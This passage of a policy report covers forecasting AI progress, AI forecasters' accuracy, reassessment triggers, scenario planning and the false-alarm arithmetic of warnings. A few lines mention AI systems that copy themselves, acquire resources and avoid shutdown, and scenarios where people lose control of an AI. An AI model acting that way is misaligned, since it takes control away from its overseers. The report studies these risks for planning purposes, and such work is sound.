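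It is less certain that such methods beat ordinary intelligence work. US agencies ran an internal prediction market, in which analysts bet on events, and researchers reported that it was more accurate than traditional analysis. Mandel (2019), who otherwise favours pooling forecasts, advised readers to be somewhat sceptical of that claim and of the idea that any advantage came from the wisdom of crowds.

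### Debate between people who disagree about AI

Teams in the Good Judgment Project helped each other partly because their questions would be answered soon. The Forecasting Research Institute studied a harder, long-term question in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It brought together 22 people with opposite views on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad. The worried group, all experts in the field, put the chance at 20%, while the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. They spent weeks discussing their reasons and looking for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

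Neither group changed its views much. One of the best cruxes they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or one percentage point out of 20. The experts and superforecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament had also still disagreed widely about AI after trying to persuade each other.

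This is consistent with Nemeth's results, because she measured how widely people thought, not whether they ended up agreeing. The debate also narrowed down what the disagreement was about. When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included other very bad outcomes, such as a collapse in population or wellbeing, the sceptics gave a probability of 30% and the worried group 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon the harm would happen and how extreme it would be, and most of the sceptics were not dismissing the danger altogether. Timing is still the main question for a government deciding what to do this decade.

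### AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on short-term questions. These systems are usually programs that take an ordinary model, such as Claude or ChatGPT, through a long research process. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reviewed their record in mid-2026. In the spring round of the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament of about 50 questions, a system from the company Preseen came third, behind two people.

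Luck has a large effect on rankings based on only fifty questions. Only two of the people and two of the AI systems in the spring top ten were in the top ten again partway through the summer round, when one of Preseen's systems was 40th. A longer-run comparison on Metaculus gave professional forecasters 36 points and the best AI systems an extrapolated score of about 31. At the recent gain of 0.9 points a month, AI would catch up in five or six months, around the turn of the year. AI was already ahead in finance, where a Preseen system beat every human in a tournament on market prices.

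Whether AI will then keep improving is disputed. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that it will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because so much of the remaining uncertainty is due to chance. They may be right that accuracy has a limit, but nobody knows how far that limit is above the accuracy of the best human forecasters.

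AI forecasts are already far cheaper than forecasts from teams of people. One AI forecaster took five minutes and $8 to estimate a 7% chance that Americans' respiratory infections would halve by 2040, while a team of superforecasters can cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks. A second AI forecaster estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5 to 10%. The agreement between these three estimates is not evidence that they are right. Many AI forecasters are built on the same few models, so they may share the same mistakes, and averaging their forecasts would then help less than averaging forecasts from people who had read different things.

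The article's author also asked the two systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, with computers verifying compliance. They put the chance at 1% and 2.2%. The author, who supports such a treaty, decided that the question was too unusual for the systems to be reliable. This may be motivated reasoning, as the author partly admits, but it may also be correct. Nobody has tested these systems on enough unusual, long-term questions to tell.

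### From elections to AI

Some of these methods should work on any subject. Whether a forecast concerns tribes or AI models, probabilities for a complete set of outcomes have to add up to 100%, and a reader can misunderstand "unlikely". Methods that rely on past outcomes are harder to transfer. The Good Judgment Project had hundreds of settled questions it could use to train forecasters, identify the best ones and adjust the pooled forecast, but far fewer questions about AI have been settled.

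Making forecasts more extreme can increase their error. Mandel and Barnes give the example of changing 75% to 90%, which squares the odds, from 3:1 to 9:1. This kind of adjustment improved the forecasts of the Canadian analysts, who were usually on the right side of 50%. But in 2022, the superforecasters gave a 9.3% chance that AI would reach the mathematics score it later reached. Squaring those odds would have lowered the forecast to 1% and raised its Brier penalty from 0.82 to 0.98. The adjustment assumes that forecasts are too cautious because each forecaster has only part of the evidence. If the forecasters instead share a wrong assumption, the adjustment makes their forecasts more confident in the wrong direction.

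Picking the forecasters with the best past scores is unreliable when nearly every AI surprise is in the same direction, because the top scores go to whoever expected the most progress. A person who answered 90% to every question about AI would have beaten both the experts and the superforecasters on the four AI results from 2022, without knowing anything about AI. If progress then slowed, the same person would do very badly. The Good Judgment Project had less of this problem because its questions covered many unrelated events, so no one could reach the top scores on a single hunch.

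The project taught its volunteers to start by looking up how often similar things have happened. This is also harder when the trend is changing, as it was for forecasters of METR's time horizon. The advice is good, but the training doesn't cover which part of the past record to use.

The findings apply best to AI questions like those in the tournament, such as whether a specific model will pass a specific test by a date within the next year. Forecasters can get feedback on these questions soon enough to learn from it, but not on questions about 2040 or 2100.

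## Proposed practices for revising assumptions in time

The methods that did best in experiments depend on quick feedback, which people judging advanced AI rarely get. Two American papers from spring 2026 have the more modest aim of helping institutions notice when a belief has gone out of date and have a response ready. They are a RAND report by Sarma and colleagues, which language models mostly drafted and human researchers directed, checked and revised, and a Hoover Institution paper by Langan Riekhof and Lin. Both papers base their proposals on past cases, and neither tests them.

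### Noticing that a belief is out of date

A reassessment trigger is an observable event, named in advance, that obliges an institution to reopen a judgement. It is meant to stop the institution from keeping an assumption after the grounds for it are gone, as Aman did in 1973. For example, Sarma and colleagues say planners should revise the assumptions behind long timelines if AI systems can complete multiweek software projects by themselves, or if they substantially automate more than half of AI research.

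Both triggers are harder to apply than they look. After METR's MirrorCode results in April 2026, one official could say that the first trigger had been met, while another could say that rebuilding an existing program does not count as a project. OpenAI's October figure of 46% looks close to the second trigger, but it covers only tasks of two to four hours that researchers chose to hand over.

Sarma and colleagues are wary of "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and scored near the maximum on tests that were supposed to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether anyone has crossed it, can block joint action, as it has in climate negotiations. A trigger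 is therefore more useful if it specifies who measures and who decides, and requires the decision-maker only to reconsider. There is no direct evidence that triggers improve judgements, and developers' habit of rewriting thresholds as their models approach them is a reason for caution.

Frequent monitoring also helps assessors avoid relying on test results that newer models have overtaken. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments will be too slow if very powerful AI arrives in the late 2020s. They would track several indicators at once, such as time horizons, scores on private tests and researchers' accounts of how much AI helps them, because each is flawed in its own way. The quick saturation of FrontierMath Tier 4 is indirect but good evidence for monitoring frequently.

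They also want outsiders to test the forecasting models that shape expectations. Small teams build these models, and nobody has systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or see how the results change under other assumptions. The AI Futures Project's assumption about research speed lasted less than a year. Outside testing might catch such an assumption earlier, but whether it would is unknown.

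The same report recommends forecasting contests on AI questions that will be settled within six to 24 months. An experiment that Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023 provides some evidence on how well this works. Feedback seems to have helped machine learning researchers, who had become better calibrated about AI test scores by the second year, but not superforecasters, who still underestimated the scores.

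### Preparing for more than one future

A government that plans around a single date for AGI, as the EU apparently did with 2050, is unprepared if that date is wrong. Sarma and colleagues propose using forecasts to develop scenarios instead. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is, and they could prepare for early and late AGI in the same way. Sarma and colleagues also propose asking forecasters conditional questions, because a minister who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening can't tell whether a particular policy would change that chance.

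Writing scenarios made predictions worse in two of the experiments that RAND's earlier review covered, so the reason to use them is to prepare rather than to predict more accurately. A list of scenarios can also become a fixed assumption. Mengesha and colleagues recall that pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations did not allow for spread by people without symptoms, which happened with Covid-19. American officials derived a list of emergency capabilities from 15 scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism. Those scenarios dated from the mid-2000s and kept shaping the list long after the threats had changed.

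One proposed remedy is to choose a few yes-or-no features in advance, such as whether somebody intends the harm and whether only a few actors have the technology, and to write a scenario for every combination. Three features give eight scenarios. Choosing the features still takes judgement, but everyone can see which ones were chosen.

Rehearsed responses are meant for cases where officials understand a warning but still act slowly. Langan Riekhof and Lin want agencies to write and practise plans for particular surprises, and to decide in advance who will speak to the public. They cite the crisis handbooks that Nordic governments send to citizens, which show that such plans exist but do not show whether they work.

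Mengesha and colleagues listed 65 capabilities a government might need, such as shutting down a deployed model, and rated 13 of them against their scenarios. They judged that a government could improvise only one of the 13, and that it would need 12 of them at once in some scenarios where people lose control of an AI system. The team did the rating itself, with at most two ratings per capability, so the numbers are illustrative. Britain went further in practice in 2026, when it assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities and, for the first time, had a red team challenge the results.

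### Getting a warning to someone who will act

Langan Riekhof and Lin blame the shock over DeepSeek's R1 on too little contact between officials and researchers. They propose regular meetings, which would require few resources. The proposal is plausible, though it rests mainly on one case. They also say scientists should work out what they could build in a rival's position, with the rival's resources. Before R1, that would have meant asking American engineers how they would train a good model on worse chips. They warn that such exercises fail if the participants know too little about the rival and reason from their own position instead.

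The same paper proposes a "policy devil's advocate", who would press leaders to prepare for events that seem unlikely. The paper's examples are contrarian units in intelligence agencies, the Catholic Church's advocate and a character in a zombie film. The experiments on dissent are discouraging, but a policy devil's advocate could be useful without changing anyone's mind if the job were to make sure a contingency plan exists.

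Reviews after a surprise usually examine what the analysts missed. Langan Riekhof and Lin would also examine why leaders did not heed the warnings, why nobody had made a plan and what harm the inaction caused. Otherwise, policymakers can blame their own failure to act on a failure of warning. The 1990 forecast about Yugoslavia shows that a correct warning can have little effect. The reviews would be fairer to leaders if they also included a sample of ignored warnings about events that never happened. Nobody appears to have tested whether such reviews change how leaders behave.

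### One assumption written out in full

According to Langan Riekhof and Lin, the hardest assumptions to notice are those that do not feel like assumptions. Writing an assumption down, along with the conditions for abandoning it, makes it easier to question. The belief that a country without the best chips cannot build competitive models is a good example because the evidence is still mixed.

In that form, the claim can't be proved wrong because "best" and "competitive" are too vague. China has also had some access to the best chips. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues list smuggling, approved sales, foreign factories supplying possible front companies, and rented cloud computers among the ways Chinese companies get them. They also report that, according to the White House, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on leading Nvidia chips in Thailand. If that is right,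 Kimi K3's results are weak evidence of what a country can do without such chips.

A record that an agency could use might look like this. The dates and thresholds are illustrative.

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Until the end of 2027, no model trained without leading American chips will come within four months of the best American models |
| Decisions that depend on it | Export controls on chips; estimates of how long defenders have to prepare |
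| Grounds | America's large advantage in computing power; the present lag; the difficulty of training on Chinese chips |
| Signs against | Strong models trained on Chinese chips; large gains in efficiency; a lag that keeps shrinking |
| Trigger | An independent tester puts such a model within six months of the best American ones, on tests chosen beforehand |
| Owner | A named official at CAISI |
| Review date | 31 January 2027, then every quarter; the assumption lapses unless the owner renews it |

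The trigger is six months and the assumption is four months, so the trigger fires before the assumption fails. The owner should add a probability that someone can score at the end of 2027.

The grounds are fairly strong. Fist and colleagues estimate that American companies have about ten times as much computing power for AI as Chinese ones and a lead of about eight months. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported in June that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded in running models but were struggling with the far more complex work of training them. In December, the founder of the Chinese developer MiniMax gave his company's new M4 model 50 out of 100 and said that limited computing power had been the biggest constraint,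 according to *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), written for a state newspaper.

Other evidence counts against the assumption. The delivery company Meituan built LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), without Nvidia hardware. It reportedly beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding tests (Udinmwen, 2026, *LongCat-2.0 outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks*). *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) found more Chinese laboratories trying domestic chips for the earlier phases of training. *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips* (Faisal, 2026) describes a 285-billion-parameter model, released in November, that China Telecom trained from start to finish on 8,192 Huawei chips. MiniMax's founder also said that a redesign had made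 the M4 model 55 times more efficient in two months.

None of this would meet the trigger, because a model's size doesn't establish its ability, Gemini 3.1 Pro was no longer the best American model by July, and the 55-fold gain is the founder's own figure. But the difficulty of training on Chinese chips supports the assumption less than it did in June, and the assumption's owner should record that now. If an agency lists the reasons for an assumption separately, it can remove one without waiting for the whole assumption to fail.

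The owner would also have to account for copying. Fist and colleagues cite an industry estimate that America's lead would grow by about seven months if Chinese companies could no longer train on American models' answers. A Chinese model could therefore meet the trigger with considerable help from American models, and the owner should record whether that counts.

CAISI is a natural owner because it already runs such tests. However, it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers the export controls and has an interest in their looking successful, so somebody outside the department should check CAISI's answer. One possible candidate is the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, which Congress set up under the Secretary of Defense in a December 2025 law. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) says the committee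 must meet every quarter and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. Its work includes studying what adversaries are doing with advanced AI and whether they are pursuing AGI, as DefenseScoop (2025) reported from the bill. Quarterly meetings are frequent for a government, but if time horizons double every three and a half months, they grow by about 80% between meetings.

This record would have given no advance warning of R1, because the trigger needs a finished model to test. Papers and patents would have given earlier signs, but many promising papers lead to nothing, so an earlier trigger would cause more false alarms.

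### The cost of false alarms

Suppose that a real change occurs in 5% of quarters. A trigger catches 90% of these changes, but also fires in 10% of the quarters in which nothing has changed. An agency that followed 250 assumptions for a year would make 1,000 quarterly checks:

| | Trigger fires | Trigger stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real change | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| No real change | 95 | 855 | 950 |
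| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Of the 140 alarms, 95 are false, or about two in three. The trigger is quite accurate, but real changes are so rare that false alarms outnumber them. The absence of an alarm is much more informative, because only 5 of the 860 quarters without one contain a real change.

After an alarm, the chance of a real change is 45 ÷ 140, or about 32%. A response is then worthwhile if its benefit, should the change be real, is more than about three times the money, time and disruption it involves. Retesting a model, phoning a few researchers or reopening the record will nearly always meet this test. Rewriting export controls or ordering a company to withdraw a product often will not, though it can if the potential harm is very large and the response cannot wait. Israel's mobilisation in April 1973 was an expensive response of this second kind.

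An agency can act on fewer false alarms by confirming each alarm before taking major action. If an independent second check has the same error rates as the first, it will confirm about 40 of the 45 true alarms and 9 or 10 of the 95 false ones. About 81% of confirmed alarms are then real. However, the second check delays the response and causes the agency to miss four or five more real changes.

If the check comes back negative, the chance of a real change falls back to its original 5%. An analyst can therefore justifiably dismiss an alarm after a good check. Aman's analysts did so after merely thinking of an innocent explanation, which is not enough.

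All these figures depend on how often real changes occur. If they occurred in 20% of quarters, 180 of the same trigger's 260 alarms would be correct, or 69%. Assumptions about AI may well go out of date that often, but nobody knows. Agencies could find out by recording every alarm and whether it proved correct.

### What to do before anyone knows

Cheap reassessment has few opponents. People disagree much more about how far governments should act while forecasts conflict.

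Sarma and colleagues set out a common argument that preparing too late would do more harm than preparing too early. If very powerful AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will have hired experts and built tests sooner than it needed to, but these are useful anyway. *Radical Optionality* adds that building the capacity to govern such AI takes years, so governments cannot wait until the AI exists to start.

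Sarma and colleagues also give the counterargument that money spent on speculative dangers is not available for present ones. Premature rules can favour large companies, hold back defensive uses of AI and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. Taken to extremes, the argument that preparing too late does more harm than preparing unnecessarily would justify almost any precaution. It is convincing for hiring testers, which costs little if the fear is mistaken, but much less convincing for banning a class of models. The report therefore prioritises measures that are useful on any timeline. It would base security rules on capabilities that models have demonstrated, and changes to labour policy on effects that economists can observe, although unemployment and retraining systems take years to build.

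In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to basing policy on probabilities of AI catastrophe. They argue that AI risk offers neither similar past events, like the car accidents an insurer can count, nor an exact model, like the one a poker player can use to calculate odds. They prefer policies that build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Measures such as faster patching, rewards for reporting software flaws, and screening of synthetic DNA orders help whether or not AI causes the harm.

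*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) argues against restricting the best AI models. Open models are only months behind, so restriction gives a few months of protection at most, and that protection can vanish at once if somebody finds a cheaper way to train. The paper also points out that for years automated tools have been far better than people at finding some software flaws. These tools were free to everyone, including attackers, and became a core part of defence.

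That precedent may not hold, since most of the flaws that Anthropic reported still had no known fix in November. Fist and colleagues argue that in biology, AI helps attackers more than defenders, because attackers mostly lack knowledge while defenders need factories and equipment. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the transition will not be smooth by default, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at risk. They also admit that governments have neglected resilience, which requires many agencies to cooperate, whereas a government can restrict a company with one order. A few months' delay could be valuable if defenders used it, so the two approaches can work together.

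Resilience also depends partly on forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor identify some measures, such as encouraging open models and competition, that would help if AI remains an ordinary technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course. Triggers are meant to help people notice when that change is needed.

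The camps are closer on near-term policy than their forecasts suggest. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) found substantial agreement on priorities. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critic's essay, says that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, but for a different reason, which is that AI is abnormal and defences must keep up with it. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues for resilience as part of competing with other countries.

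Mengesha and colleagues looked for agreement of this kind in their pilot. They ranked government capabilities under several rules, such as choosing whatever helps in most scenarios or insuring only against the worst. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. If a larger study confirmed this, governments could start on those before deciding how much risk to accept. The researchers concede that the method still contains a hidden forecast, because it gives every scenario equal weight and the result therefore depends on which scenarios are chosen.

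Others worry more about what frightened governments will do than about AI arriving unannounced. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the United States once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Fist and colleagues fear that a public backlash will produce crude measures such as broad bans on data centres. When they wrote, fourteen American states were considering moratoria, and New York had paused permits for the largest sites.

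But keeping quiet would not remove the danger of overreaction, because people who first hear of a risk when it harms them are likely to demand drastic action. Fist and colleagues conclude that governments should prepare narrow measures early that, among other conditions, target only work that could do serious and irreversible harm, have few downsides if the risk turns out not to be real, and avoid creating a regulator that is easy to misuse. An agency that fears an overreaction can propose a small, reversible response alongside its warning rather than understate the probability, which would calm its leaders but mislead them about the risk.
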